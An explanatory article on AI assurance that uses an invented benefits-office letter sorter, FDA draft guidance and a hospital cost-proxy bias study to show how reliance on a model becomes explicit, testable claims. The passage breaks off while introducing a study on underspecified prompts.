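# How assurance teams turn reliance on an AI system into explicit, testable claims

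## Assurance, claims and evidence

Assurance is the work of giving people justified confidence that stated claims about a system are true. The word came from accountancy and later spread to fields such as cyber security and quality management, according to the UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024). For an AI system, this means measuring how it behaves, evaluating the measurements against an agreed benchmark, and communicating the outcome to whoever has to decide whether to trust the system, such as a manager, a regulator or a member of staff who has to use it.

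*Systems and software engineering* (2025), a vocabulary that ISO, IEC and IEEE maintain jointly, defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim holds or will hold, so the word covers what assurance work produces as well as the work itself. ISO/IEC/IEEE add in a note that assurance is by definition about a claim. Nobody can therefore assure a model in general, and an assurance team cannot start until someone states what should be true of the model. According to ISO/IEC/IEEE, people usually want such grounds before they depend on a system, especially a complex or novel one, and the more they depend on it, the stronger the grounds they ask for.

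### A benefits office and its post

In this invented example, a city benefits office receives 10,000 letters a month and uses a language model (a program that reads and writes ordinary prose) to sort them into urgent and routine. Of these letters, 200 (2%) are urgent and 800 (8%) are not in English. Staff leave the routine pile unopened for 15 working days. The only written expectation is that the model should "sort the post accurately".

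Suppose the model marks every letter routine. It is right about the 9,800 routine letters, so its accuracy, the share of letters it sorts correctly, is 98%, but all 200 urgent letters wait three weeks.

Now take a model that marks 180 of the 200 urgent letters as urgent, along with 300 routine ones. Staff could find nine tenths of the urgent post by opening 480 letters, which is a real help. But this model makes 320 mistakes, so its accuracy is 96.8%, and the useless model does better on the only expectation written down. Accuracy is a good measure for some jobs, but here the two kinds of mistake have very different consequences, and nobody at the office has said so in a form that a test could use.

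### What a claim is

ISO/IEC/IEEE define a claim as a "true-false statement about the limitations on the values" of a clearly defined property. A claim also includes "limitations on the uncertainty" about whether the values stay within those limits. Both limitations apply for a stated period and under stated conditions.

A note to the definition lists seven things a claim may contain, three of which are types of uncertainty. For everyday work, the seven can be grouped into five parts if the period is included in the conditions and the system is listed separately. The table shows these five parts for the benefits office.

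| Part | Benefits-office example | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| System and version | Release 3 of the letter sorter, with its current instructions | The supplier updates the model and nobody knows whether the claim still applies |
| Property | Sensitivity: the share of urgent letters that the sorter marks urgent | Each reader supplies a private meaning of "accurate" |
| Limit | At least 95% | Any result can pass |
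| Population and conditions | All letters that reach the office in the next six months, in any language | A good result on English letters passes for a good result on all letters |
| Required certainty | 95% confidence | One lucky batch of test letters settles the question |

The claim can be stated in one sentence: over the next six months, release 3 of the sorter will mark as urgent at least 95% of the urgent letters that reach the office, in any language, and the evidence must support this with 95% confidence. Both figures are placeholders. The claim is either true or false, and it lets the office discuss how many missed letters it can accept, which "sort the post accurately" did not. A sorter that only just meets the limit leaves ten urgent letters a month in the routine pile, and the office may find that unacceptable.

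The limit and the required certainty look alike, but the limit is how well the system must perform, and the required certainty is how sure the team must be that it does. A sorter that catches only 90% of urgent letters will still catch all 20 in a batch of 20 about one time in eight, so a perfect score on a test that small is weak support for a 95% limit. How large the test has to be depends on the tolerance. ISO/IEC/IEEE add that it is often worth spending money to reduce the uncertainty about a value, even when the estimate stays the same, because the decision then has a better basis.

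### Things that resemble claims

An **expectation** is a belief, often unspoken, about what the system will do. A supervisor at the benefits office may expect a letter about an eviction to reach a caseworker the same day. Even if the supervisor is right, nobody can test the expectation without knowing which letters it covers and how many may be late, and others can't object to it unless the supervisor states it.

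A **requirement** expresses a need, such as "The sorter shall mark at least 95% of urgent letters as urgent." The office could write that before any sorter existed. A claim asserts that a particular system meets the requirement. People confuse the two because their wording can be almost identical.

A **metric** is a way of measuring. Sensitivity is a metric, and the bare word is neither true nor false.

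A **test result** is harder to distinguish from a claim because it can also be true or false. "On 3 June the sorter marked 48 of 50 urgent test letters as urgent" describes 50 letters on one day, but the office wants to know how the sorter will handle letters that have not arrived yet. Drawing a conclusion about those letters requires an argument, and the test result is evidence in it.

An **advertising statement** such as "best-in-class accuracy for the public sector" doesn't specify the class or how accuracy is measured, so nothing that happens at the office could show it to be false.

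The word "claim" is also confusing because a related standard uses it for suppliers' statements. ISO/IEC 17029 defines a claim as information that a client declares and an outside body then checks; the definition appears in *claim*, a glossary entry from the Serbian standards institute (ISS). This information should be clearly identifiable and open to consistent evaluation, which rules out advertising. It may still not be a claim in the stricter sense, since a client can declare a figure for last year without stating how certain it is.

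Guidance for AI teams can also be imprecise. *Annexe 5*, from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, gives "system is sufficiently robust" as a sample claim. Under the ISO/IEC/IEEE wording, this claim is incomplete because it doesn't specify what the system must be robust enough for, or against which disturbances. Practitioners use the term "concretion" for replacing such a phrase with a precise one and justifying the replacement.

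### How claims, arguments and evidence form an assurance case

Evidence consists of test results, records or analyses offered for or against a claim. An argument is the reasoning that connects evidence to a claim. An assurance case is a structured argument that links a main claim, through smaller claims, to evidence, so that a reviewer can see the claims, the argument and the evidence. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, points out that standards and guidelines usually list only the evidence a developer must produce and leave the claim and the argument unstated.

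For the benefits office, the main claim would be the sentence about release 3. Under it might come four smaller claims, each with its own evidence:

- In a test, the sorter marked enough urgent letters as urgent to support the 95% limit with 95% confidence. The evidence is the test record.
- The test letters were a random sample of the office's post. The evidence is the log of how staff picked them.
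- The labels "urgent" and "routine" on the test letters were right. The evidence is a record of two caseworkers who read each letter separately.
- The release in the test is the release now in use. The evidence is the supplier's installation record.

The argument also assumes that the mix of letters will not change much in six months. If this assumption and the four smaller claims are all true, the test is evidence of how the system will handle future letters, and so supports the main claim. Without the installation record, the test is still sound, but the system tested may not be the one installed.

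Many teams draw such a case as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), uses rectangles for claims ("goals"), circles for references to evidence ("solutions") and parallelograms for the reasoning between goals ("strategies"). Ovals hold assumptions, which the case's author deliberately leaves unsupported. SCSC warns that drawing an argument in the notation does not make it true. A reader can use the diagram to find the weak step and object to it.

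The practice began in hazardous industries. According to Rushby, British nuclear engineers were writing safety cases, narrative accounts of why a plant's design was safe, from the 1950s. In 1972 a government committee under Lord Robens argued that those who create a risk should control it, and that regulators should set goals without prescribing methods. Support for the idea grew after an accident at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28 people in 1974 and an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 in 1988. The official inquiry into Piper Alpha recommended safety cases for the offshore industry. Reportable offshore accidents in the UK fell by more than 75% within a decade of the change, though a before-and-after comparison cannot establish how much of the fall was due to safety cases. Safety cases began to include an explicit argument in the late 1970s, when nuclear engineers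 found that they had no good way to fit a computer-based shutdown system into their narrative. Researchers at the University of York developed Goal Structuring Notation in the early 1990s, influenced by the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, whose model of argument connects a claim to its grounds through a "warrant" and allows for rebuttals and for qualifiers such as "probably". Assurance cases extend the method from safety to other properties, such as security.

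People disagree about how strict the argument has to be. No case can guarantee its main claim, because the evidence is always incomplete. Rushby wants to confine that doubt to the steps where evidence directly supports a claim. Reviewers should weigh that evidence and decide whether it passes a threshold. Where smaller claims support a larger one, he wants the step to be deductive, meaning that if the smaller claims are true, the larger one must be. He argues that reviewers of a deductive step know exactly what to check, whereas a step that only "suggests" its conclusion has a gap of unknown size. He regrets Toulmin's influence for much the same reason. He concedes that deductive steps may be hard to write for real systems, but says the difficulty was always there and looser reasoning only hid it. He called the proposal radical and left open whether it would work in practice.

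The official definition has since moved some way towards his position. In ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2019), an assurance case had only to support the contention that its main claim was satisfied. The 2025 edition requires a "convincing and sound argument", where sound means that the conclusion follows from the premises and every premise is true. Taken literally, this excludes any case with a false premise, which seems too strict for a document written before the outcome is known. The new definition also leaves out the 2019 list of contents, which unfortunately removes the justification for the choice of main claim, on which much depends.

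Others try to put numbers on the doubt. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, attach three values to each element of a case: belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. With *r* pieces of evidence in favour, *s* against and a constant *W*, usually 2,

belief = *r* / (*r* + *s* + *W*), disbelief = *s* / (*r* + *s* + *W*), uncertainty = *W* / (*r* + *s* + *W*).

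Two favourable items and none against give a belief of 0.5 and an uncertainty of 0.5. Eighteen favourable items give 0.9 and 0.1. Further rules carry these values up through the argument to the main claim. This helps readers tell thin evidence from conflicting evidence, a difference that a single probability can hide. However, *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023), by researchers at Germany's Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems, points out that quantitative schemes of this kind need reliable starting confidence values, which are partly a matter of judgement.

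An assurance case can also fail because it lacks claims, evidence or a sound argument connecting them. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices to assess how well they suit AI systems that pursue goals through chains of actions. They write that claims without evidence give unfounded confidence, while evidence without claims comes from unfocused testing that satisfies a process but doesn't inform judgement. They worry most about cases that have both claims and evidence but no sound argument connecting them, which give only the appearance of assurance. They conclude that the documented methods cannot support broad claims about how such systems behave as a whole, but could support narrower claims if the methods mature.

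The benefits office has the second of these problems, evidence without a claim. It could commission a test, receive a figure of 98% and still not know how well the system sorts urgent post. ISO/IEC/IEEE distinguish confidence that a system meets its specification from confidence that the specification meets real needs, and a specification of "at least 95% accurate" would give the office only the first. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* calls the difference between what people intend and what they specify the "semantic gap", and lists the transfer of decisions from people to machines as one of its causes. A clerk sorting the post would have known that an eviction notice cannot wait three weeks, so nobody had to write that down.

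## What it means to rely on a model

Before the benefits office can improve on "sort the post accurately", it has to work out what it relies on the sorter to do. Relying on a system means acting or planning on the assumption that it will behave in a certain way. The office relies on the sorter to keep urgent letters out of the routine pile. Staff may never have said so, but they leave that pile unopened for 15 working days, which would make no sense if they assumed it held eviction notices.

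### Reliance, trust, use and intended use

The definition follows Richard Holton, who wrote in 1994 that to rely on something happening, he only needs to plan on it happening, without being certain that it will. Many philosophers agree with him, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*. The office may have serious doubts about the sorter and still rely on it, because it lacks the staff to open 10,000 letters on the days they arrive. A survey of the staff's confidence in the sorter would therefore be a poor guide to how much they rely on it.

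Most philosophers think **trust** is reliance plus something else, but they disagree about what. Annette Baier argued that people who trust someone also count on that person's goodwill towards them, so they can be betrayed, whereas people who merely rely on something can only be disappointed, as when an alarm clock breaks. Monitoring also separates the two. Beyond some point, people who monitor someone more closely trust that person less, but an office that audits its sorter every week may depend on it as heavily as before. Some philosophers treat trust as only a judgement that the risk of relying on someone is low, and critics object that this leaves no difference between trust and reliance. An assurance team does not need to settle the debate, because its tests and records bear on whether the sorter will behave as the office supposes, which matters whether or not anyone can trust a machine.

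**Use** is also different from reliance. If staff ran the sorter for a month but still opened every letter on the day it came, they would be using it without relying on it to find urgent post. A housing team that plans its home visits around the number of letters in the urgent pile relies on the sorter, even if the team has never used or heard of it.

The developer's **intended use** is what the developer says the system is for. Suppose the supplier sells the sorter to "help staff prioritise correspondence". A sorter that puts most of the urgent letters near the top does that. But the office leaves letters labelled routine unread for three weeks, which demands much more of the sorter, and the supplier may never have tested for it. Good evidence about the intended use can therefore leave untested the office's supposition that these letters can wait.

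### What must be true besides the model's behaviour

Even if the sorter behaves exactly as the office supposes, a tenant's letter won't be answered unless someone opens the urgent pile. In a 1997 paper, *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering*, the software engineers Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson developed a scheme for separating what a system does from what has to happen around it. Zave recalls that they had been puzzled by basic issues such as control, and felt unable to write meaningful specifications until they understood those issues better.

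The scheme has three parts, which the University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a page for software students, defines briefly:

- The requirement, R, is what the customer wants to be true of the world because of the machine.
- Domain knowledge, W, is what is true of the surroundings without the machine or in spite of it.
- The specification, S, is behaviour that engineers can build into the machine directly and that helps to satisfy the requirement.

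The parts fit together when S and W entail R:

S, W ⊢ R

The symbol ⊢ means that R follows from the statements to its left. If everything in S and W is true, R must also be true.

W is necessary because a machine takes part in only some of what happens around it. The sorter labels letters, but it doesn't open envelopes, phone landlords or decide who works on Fridays. The office's requirement is about what happens to tenants, so only premises about the surroundings can connect the label to the tenant. Zave writes that, for requirements, the environment "is not the most important thing--it is the only thing".

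When the system is an AI model, the specification S becomes a set of claims about what the model does. Zave and Jackson had in mind behaviour that engineers could implement directly, but nobody can directly implement "recognises 95% of urgent letters". A supplier trains or instructs a model, then measures what it does. The argument that the requirement R is met can therefore be no stronger than the evidence for the claims in S.

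Suppose the benefits office writes down the following:

- R: No urgent letter waits more than one working day before a caseworker opens it.
- S: The sorter marks at least 95% of urgent letters as urgent.
- W: Staff open everything in the urgent pile within one working day, and open the routine pile after 15 working days.

R does not follow from S, because S allows ten urgent letters a month into the routine pile, where they wait three weeks. A limit of 99% would still allow two. R would follow only if the limit were 100%, and no test on a finite number of letters can establish that a sorter never misses one.

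The office can weaken R to "At least 95% of urgent letters reach a caseworker within one working day", which does follow if R and S cover the same period. A promise about a fixed number of misses is harder to support. The claim about release 3 covers six months, in which about 1,200 urgent letters arrive, so it permits about 60 misses, and 20 of them could fall in one month. The claim therefore doesn't support a promise of "no more than ten a month". That promise also needs a premise about volume, because if a change in the benefit rules doubled the urgent post, the same 95% would permit about 120 misses.

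Or the office can add a second safeguard by having a clerk check the routine pile every day and pull out anything urgent. If the clerk never missed a letter, the original R would follow, but the clerk would be doing much of the work the office bought the sorter to do. If the clerk caught nine in ten of the sorter's misses, about one urgent letter a month would still wait, so the office might still have to remove the word "no" from R.

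A change that takes less work is for staff to open the routine pile after five working days instead of 15. No urgent letter would then wait longer than five days, however badly the sorter performed, provided that staff kept to the schedule. They would have to clear ten days of backlog once, after which they would open about as many letters a day as they do now. The office would still rely on the sorter for speed, but no longer to prevent a three-week wait. R would have to allow a five-day wait, which may be too long for an eviction, but the office would at least be debating how long an urgent letter can wait.

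### Hidden reliance

A hidden reliance is an unwritten premise in S or W that the entailment depends on. To look for one, a team can assume that every written premise about the model is true, then try to describe a case in which people still don't get what they need.

Suppose the requirement is the weaker one, that 95% of urgent letters reach a caseworker within a working day, and a release marks every letter urgent. Its sensitivity is 100%, so S is true. But the urgent pile now receives all 10,000 letters, nearly 500 each working day, and staff can't keep up. When the office wrote that staff open the whole urgent pile within a day, it didn't notice that this depends on the pile staying small. S also needs a limit on false alarms, for instance that the sorter marks no more than 600 letters a month as urgent, and the office has to test that limit separately from sensitivity.

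Some people also hand their letters in at the front desk, and if the receptionist puts those straight into the routine pile, the sorter never sees them. The caseworkers who label the test letters may use "urgent" for anything with a printed deadline, while R is about harm to the person who wrote the letter. An undated, handwritten letter from someone who has run out of food would then be labelled routine, and a sorter could score 100% on the test while putting every letter like it in the routine pile.

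Rushby asks for the same strict entailment in assurance cases. This standard is awkward because it requires endless premises. For example, R also depends on the building not burning down and on staff coming back after the weekend. A team could never finish writing down every such premise, so it needs a way to choose which ones to include.

### Load-bearing assumptions

Any significant plan contains dozens or hundreds of assumptions, most of them harmless. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, a 2002 book on a method from the American research organisation RAND, Dewar advises planners to worry most about assumptions that are both "load-bearing" and "vulnerable". An assumption is load-bearing if the plan's success depends heavily on it, and vulnerable if future events could overturn it. In Dewar's example, someone planning a romantic dinner at a restaurant has thought about the weather, the traffic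 and the reservation, but may never have wondered whether the guest eats seafood, even though asking would take a moment and an allergy would ruin the evening.

The table applies the two tests to some of the benefits office's assumptions.

| Assumption | If it is false | How vulnerable it is |
|---|---|---|
| Staff open the urgent pile within a working day | Letters wait even when the sorter gets them right | Very, during holidays or after a surge in post |
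| The supplier does not change the release | The test results may no longer apply | Very, because the supplier decides |
| Every urgent letter passes through the sorter | Some letters get no check at all | Moderately, since a new front-desk routine could break it |
| The office building stays open | Nobody opens anything | Hardly at all over six months |

All four assumptions bear a load, but the office can leave the building to its insurers.

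Dewar recommends three responses to an assumption that is load-bearing and vulnerable. A signpost is an event or threshold that warns planners that the assumption is failing. A shaping action makes the assumption more likely to hold, and a hedging action prepares for its failure. For the assumption about the release, the signpost could be a change in the version number that the sorter records with each label. As a shaping action, the office could write a month's notice of any update into the contract. As a hedge, it could keep two people in practice at sorting by hand.

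People also forget assumptions over time. Dewar describes organisations that make a plan work and then forget why it worked, so its assumptions survive only in standard procedures and habits. The 15-day rule at the benefits office could easily have such a history. It was safe enough while a clerk who understood evictions sorted the letters, but then the office replaced the clerk with a model and kept the rule. A remedy can also add assumptions. If the office hires someone to look through the routine pile, it assumes that this person can recognise an urgent letter in a language other than English.

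The evidence for the method is thin, as Dewar more or less admits. The surprises it has prevented are hard to count, so Dewar offers experiences from applying it. In one, a manufacturer's plans in late 2000 appeared to assume that the economy would keep growing. The head of planning was surprised to hear this and agreed to consider a downturn, but the market turned before the company had fully done so. Dewar reports that a typical application finds one or two implicit assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. These are a developer's accounts of his own method. They make it believable that an outsider can spot what planners have missed, but they don't show how often the planners then did better.

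### How FDA grades reliance on a model

Drug companies face a version of the office's problem when they use a model to help show that a medicine is safe, effective or well made. In January 2025, the US medicines regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), proposed a way of handling it in a draft guidance document, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*. The guidance covers animal and human studies, manufacturing and the monitoring of drugs already on sale. It excludes drug discovery and internal paperwork that doesn't affect patients or the reliability of studies. The method has seven steps, and a company completes the first three before it plans any test of the model.

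Under FDA's framework, a company first defines the question of interest, which is the specific question, decision or concern that the model will help to address. It then defines the context of use, which is the model's specific role and scope in answering that question. The company describes what it will model, how it will use the output, and whether other evidence will count towards the answer. FDA distinguishes context of use from intended use, a legal term that can determine whether a model counts as a medical device.

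Then the company assesses model risk, by which FDA means the possibility that the model's output leads to a wrong decision and so to harm. The assessment combines two independent ratings, and risk rises with either. Model influence is how much the output contributes to the answer relative to the other evidence. Decision consequence is how significant the harm would be if the decision were wrong, and FDA recommends considering both its severity and its probability. Because model risk is not intrinsic to the model, the same model can be high-risk in one job and low-risk in another.

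#### Sending trial participants home

In the FDA's first hypothetical example, a company is developing Drug A, which can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, all participants stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. Data from those trials showed that some participants were at low risk, so for a new study the company wants to use a model to predict each participant's risk from baseline characteristics and laboratory values. Participants predicted to be at low risk would go home after dosing and be monitored only as outpatients.

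The question of interest is which participants are at low risk of the reaction and don't need to stay. The model divides participants into low-risk and high-risk groups, and nothing else determines who goes home, so its influence is high. The consequence of an error is also high, because a participant wrongly sent home could have the reaction in a place without proper treatment. FDA therefore rates the model risk as high.

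Zave and Jackson's scheme reveals a premise that FDA does not discuss. In the earlier trials, staff were on hand to treat reactions early. If this kept some reactions mild, and the company counted only severe ones, then some participants look low-risk in the data because they were in hospital. The new study would remove that protection from these people. Whether this matters depends on how the company recorded reactions, so somebody should check this before relying on the model.

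#### Checking how full the vials are

Drug B is an injectable medicine in vials that hold several doses. The manufacturer wants a model to examine images of every vial and flag any with the wrong volume. The question of interest is whether the vials meet the specification for fill volume. A wrong answer has serious consequences because an underfilled vial could lead to medication errors, for example if a nurse has to pool two vials for a single dose.

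Here, though, the manufacturer also measures the volume in a representative sample from each batch before release. Because the release decision doesn't depend on the model alone, FDA rates the model's influence as low and the model risk as medium. An independent check lowers risk only by lowering the model's influence. It doesn't change the consequence of a wrong decision, which FDA wants companies to judge without regard to how they use the model.

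How much sampling lowers the model's influence depends on the type of fault. Suppose the manufacturer measures 20 vials from a batch of 10,000. If a faulty nozzle underfills three vials in ten, the sample will almost certainly include at least one of them. If only ten vials in the batch are underfilled, the sample has about a 2% chance of including any. For such scattered faults, the model is almost the only safeguard, so rating its influence as "low" seems to understate it. The manufacturer could address this by asking two questions of interest, one about the batch and one about the single vial, and rating the model's influence on each.

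#### What follows from the rating

The rating determines how much evidence the company needs. FDA wants stricter acceptance criteria and more detail for high-risk models, and may ask for very little about some low-risk ones. The remaining steps are to plan the assessment, carry it out, document the results and decide whether the model is adequate for its context of use. If it isn't, the company can reduce the model's influence, make the assessment more rigorous or revise the context of use, according to a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring in C&M Health Law (2025). The benefits office could similarly reduce the sorter's influence by adding a clerk, or require less of the sorter by weakening R.

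FDA took comments on the draft guidance until April 2025. Davies (2026), in *The FDA*, still described it as a draft in early February 2026, and a timeline in Drug Discovery News' *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development* lists it as "still pending finalization". Al-Faruque (2026), in *EMA, FDA issue joint AI guiding principles for drug developers*, reported in January 2026 that FDA and its European counterpart had issued ten joint principles for AI in drug development, which also recommend an approach based on risk. Neither the draft nor a final version of the guidance would bind companies, since FDA lets them take another route that satisfies the law.

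### A health programme that relied on cost

FDA's examples are hypothetical. A real, historical case of hidden reliance comes from American hospitals that used a commercial risk score to choose patients for extra care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied the score at one large academic hospital, using data from 2013 to 2015.

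The hospital ran a programme that gave patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The score ranked patients by how much their care was likely to cost in the coming year. Patients at or above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and doctors considered the others above the 55th for the programme. The vendor had left race out of the inputs.

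The researchers compared 6,079 patients who identified as Black with 43,539 who identified as White. At any given score, the two groups went on to have about the same costs, so the score predicted costs as its developer intended. The researchers then compared the patients' health using diagnoses and laboratory results. At the threshold for automatic entry, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic conditions than White patients, an average of 4.8 against 3.8. This difference arose because Black patients generated about $1,801 a year less in costs than equally ill White patients, in part due to having less access to care.

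In the terms of the scheme:

- R: The patients with the greatest medical need get the extra care.
- S: The score ranks patients correctly by future cost.
- W: Cost reflects medical need in the same way for all groups of patients.

S was roughly true and W was false. A test of how accurately the score predicted cost would have given good results, about equally good for Black and White patients. The researchers estimated that if the hospital gave places to sicker Black patients ahead of healthier White ones until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold, the share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically would rise from 17.7% to 46.5%. The doctors who made the final enrolment decisions corrected only a small part of the gap.

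A programme meant to reduce next year's spending could reasonably select patients by expected cost, and the premise W would then hardly matter. The trouble came from using a prediction of cost to answer a question about need. Showing that W was false would still have required someone to compare cost with illness, group by group. But the hospital's own records held the data for that comparison, and writing W down would have given somebody a reason to make it.

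Obermeyer and colleagues took their findings to the vendor, which confirmed the pattern in a national set of about 3.7 million patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients with the same scores. When the two teams built a score that predicted health as well as cost, the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. This result does not establish what hospitals later installed. In 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act about tools that support decisions on patient care. It required health providers that take federal money to make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. A list of inputs would not have exposed the fault in this score, which lay in what the score predicted. The 2019 figures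 describe one product and one hospital more than ten years ago, so they do not measure the error rate of health algorithms today.

### Common kinds of hidden reliance

The premise about cost is an example of reliance on a proxy. Five kinds of hidden reliance are common enough to be worth looking for by name:

- Reliance on a proxy is the supposition that what a model measures or predicts can stand for what people care about, as cost stood for medical need.
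- Reliance on a human check is the supposition that somebody will catch the model's mistakes, which requires that person to have the time, the knowledge and some reason to disagree with it.
- Reliance on default behaviour is the supposition that a model will go on doing something that nobody asked it to do, such as treating any letter that mentions a court as urgent.
- Reliance on stable inputs is the supposition that future cases will resemble those in the training data and the tests, and FDA uses the term "data drift" for what happens when they stop doing so.
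- Reliance on the system not doing something is the supposition that it will stay within its job, so that a sorter with access to the office's email, for example, never answers a letter itself.

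## Why teams cannot say what they rely on

Many teams have never written down their suppositions, though each of these would fit in a sentence. Studies of AI teams point to five explanations. Some projects begin without a defined problem. In others, managers, domain experts and data scientists each hold part of the knowledge. Training a model on examples lets a team skip writing the rules that a programmer would have needed. Staff leave without having recorded their reasons. And general-purpose models do many useful things without being asked, so people may not notice that they depend on those things. These explanations can all be true, but the evidence for some is much better than for others.

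### Projects that begin without a defined problem

For RAND's *The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects* (2024), researchers asked 65 data scientists and engineers, each with at least five years' experience of AI or machine learning in industry or academia, why AI projects fail. The most common cause was that people in the business misunderstand, or fail to communicate, which problem the model should solve. In one of RAND's examples, business leaders need a model that finds the most profitable price for a product, but they get one that finds the price that sells the most units. Such a model could pass all its developers' tests, because the tests would measure sales.

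The interviewees were technical staff, who have an obvious reason to blame managers, and the managers might have given a different account. TechSpot and others also reported that the study found that 80% of AI projects fail, but RAND had taken that figure from existing estimates, and 65 interviews about failure could not have produced it.

Other studies found the same complaint. *A Meta-Summary of Challenges in Building Products with ML Components* (Nahar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) combined 50 studies in which researchers had interviewed or surveyed practitioners. The 43 studies that gave counts reported 947 interviews and 3,811 survey responses, though some people may have taken part in more than one study. In 17 of the 50, practitioners said that vague problem specifications made it hard to connect business goals to a measure of performance. Some described exploratory projects that began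 with no clear business goal. Practitioners in 17 studies, not all the same ones, also complained of unrealistic expectations, such as customers who demanded no false alarms. These are counts of studies, and a study about fairness might never ask about goals, so 17 out of 50 doesn't mean that a third of teams have the problem.

Alves, Kalinowski and colleagues surveyed practitioners between January and April 2022 for *Status Quo and Problems of Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning* (2023), and analysed 188 complete responses from 25 countries. Respondents rated understanding the problem and its requirements as the most relevant and most complex of seven project stages. Asked about the main difficulties at that stage, they often named trouble understanding the business and unclear goals.

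Almost 17% said that their projects typically did not document requirements at all. The published 95% confidence interval for this figure, 16.8% to 17.1%, is far too narrow for 171 answers. It appears to describe the average of the 1,000 resamples that the researchers drew from those answers. A standard calculation gives about 11% to 23%, but even that assumes a random sample, and the researchers sent the survey to partner companies and shared it on social media.

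All this evidence except RAND's predates ChatGPT. Nahar and colleagues searched for papers from 2010 to 2022, and Alves and colleagues closed their survey seven months before ChatGPT's release. The teams in these studies mostly trained their own models for a single task.

### Knowledge that no one person holds

In the survey, which let respondents choose more than one role, 56% said project leaders handled requirements and 55% said data scientists did. Only 11% mentioned requirements engineers, the specialists who work out and document what a system must do. These figures partly reflect who answered, since most respondents were data scientists or project leaders and only two were requirements engineers. When asked which activities were hardest, 67% chose managing customers' expectations, while only 29% chose drawing out and analysing requirements. These may be the same problem, because it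 is hard for a team to manage expectations it hasn't drawn out.

Vogelsang and Borg (2019), in *Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning*, describe how the split works in practice. They interviewed four data scientists, two in research and two in industry, for about an hour each. Four interviews cannot show how common a problem is, but these include some useful detail. One interviewee said that customers don't understand the performance measures. He preferred to give them the model's lift, which is how many times better it does than random choice. If women aged 20 to 40 make up 15% of a population, and 60% of the people a model selects are in that group, its lift is 60 ÷ 15 = 4. Customers may find lift easier to follow, but somebody who knows the business still has to decide whether 4 is enough.

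The same interviewee had seen models that performed well in development and were useless in operation. Staff at the client organisation had entered the training data to satisfy an incentive scheme, so the data didn't reflect reality. The project relied on those records being true, and the staff who presumably knew otherwise weren't building the model.

A longer study, described in Stanford HAI's *Why Corporate AI Projects Succeed or Fail* (2025), suggests when developers can bring such knowledge together. Arvind Karunakaran and two colleagues studied software developers at a multinational fashion company from October 2019 to December 2023, comparing two projects by the same developers. The first, which succeeded, was a tool for distributing products through the supply chain. About ten allocation specialists, who all reported to one boss, made the distribution decisions. They did the task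 in much the same way and considered it central to their jobs, so they were willing to explain it.

The second tool was meant to improve "retail productivity", the ratio of a shop's sales to its payroll costs. The developers needed the knowledge of nearly 200 store managers, who reported to different people and often saw the ratio as a minor part of running a shop. The shops also differed in their customers and staff. This project failed, and the developers' inexperience cannot explain why it failed when the first did not, because they had more experience by then. But the projects differed in several ways, and two projects at one company cannot show which difference mattered most.

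The store managers' knowledge was scattered and varied from shop to shop, so even a developer who interviewed all 200 might not have found one description of good performance that suited everyone. The researchers suggest that a narrower project might have done better, perhaps one covering the 10 or 20 worst-performing shops. They also recommend having a go-between for experts and developers, and having managers require the experts to answer developers' emails.

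### Training on examples instead of writing rules

If the benefits office had commissioned a conventional program to sort its post, a programmer would have had to write rules for what counts as urgent, and would soon have had to ask somebody how to treat letters about evictions. With machine learning, caseworkers can label a few thousand old letters, and training finds a pattern in them. Nobody has to explain the labels, and training will finish even if the team has left such questions undecided.

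Vogelsang and Borg argue that this change moves decisions to data scientists, who choose and prepare the data, define what training should optimise and check the result. Each choice affects what the system does for its users, but a data scientist may make it only because it improves the model's score.

Some things are also hard to state before training. One interviewee complained that, under data protection law, a team is supposed to know in advance which personal data a model will need. He might expect to need 20 out of 100 items about each person, but he couldn't know which 20 until he had built the model. This makes it hard to state claims about how a model will work. Claims about results are less affected, since the office can decide how many urgent letters may wait without knowing which words the sorter will respond to.

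Practitioners also have trouble specifying results. In 19 of the 50 studies that Nahar and colleagues combined, practitioners said that a lack of specifications made models hard to test. Almost no other complaint appeared in as many studies. Nobody expects a model to be right every time, so the team has to say how many mistakes are acceptable and of what kind, which practitioners found difficult.

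Conventional software projects have similar trouble, so training on examples cannot be the whole explanation. Alves and colleagues compared their results with earlier surveys of such projects and found different practices but comparable problems. Nahar and colleagues also say that many of the difficulties are old, and suspect that machine learning makes them worse, though their study could not test this. Their suspicion seems reasonable, because a programmer who reaches a case nobody has thought about must choose what the program will do, and may ask, while a team that trains a model can deliver a working product without ever discussing the case.

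### Reasons that leave with the staff

The evidence about staff turnover is weaker. Practitioners in the studies that Nahar and colleagues combined warned that decisions about a model gradually become invisible if nobody records them. Data scientists may try many ways of cleaning the data and adjusting the model, and the final code doesn't show why they rejected the alternatives. Some practitioners also said that undocumented knowledge within a team had made later deployments harder. These accounts suggest that departures do damage, but they don't measure how often a team loses track of what it relies on because someone has left.

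Staff departures probably explain why some assumptions are hard to recover more than why nobody wrote them down. The benefits office's 15-day rule may be an example.

### Models that fill gaps unasked

Developers instruct general-purpose language models by writing prompts in ordinary language, but a prompt need not state everything they want. Even a short one often produces good results, because the model supplies much of what the developers left out. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested how far developers can depend on this in *What Prompts Don't Say*.

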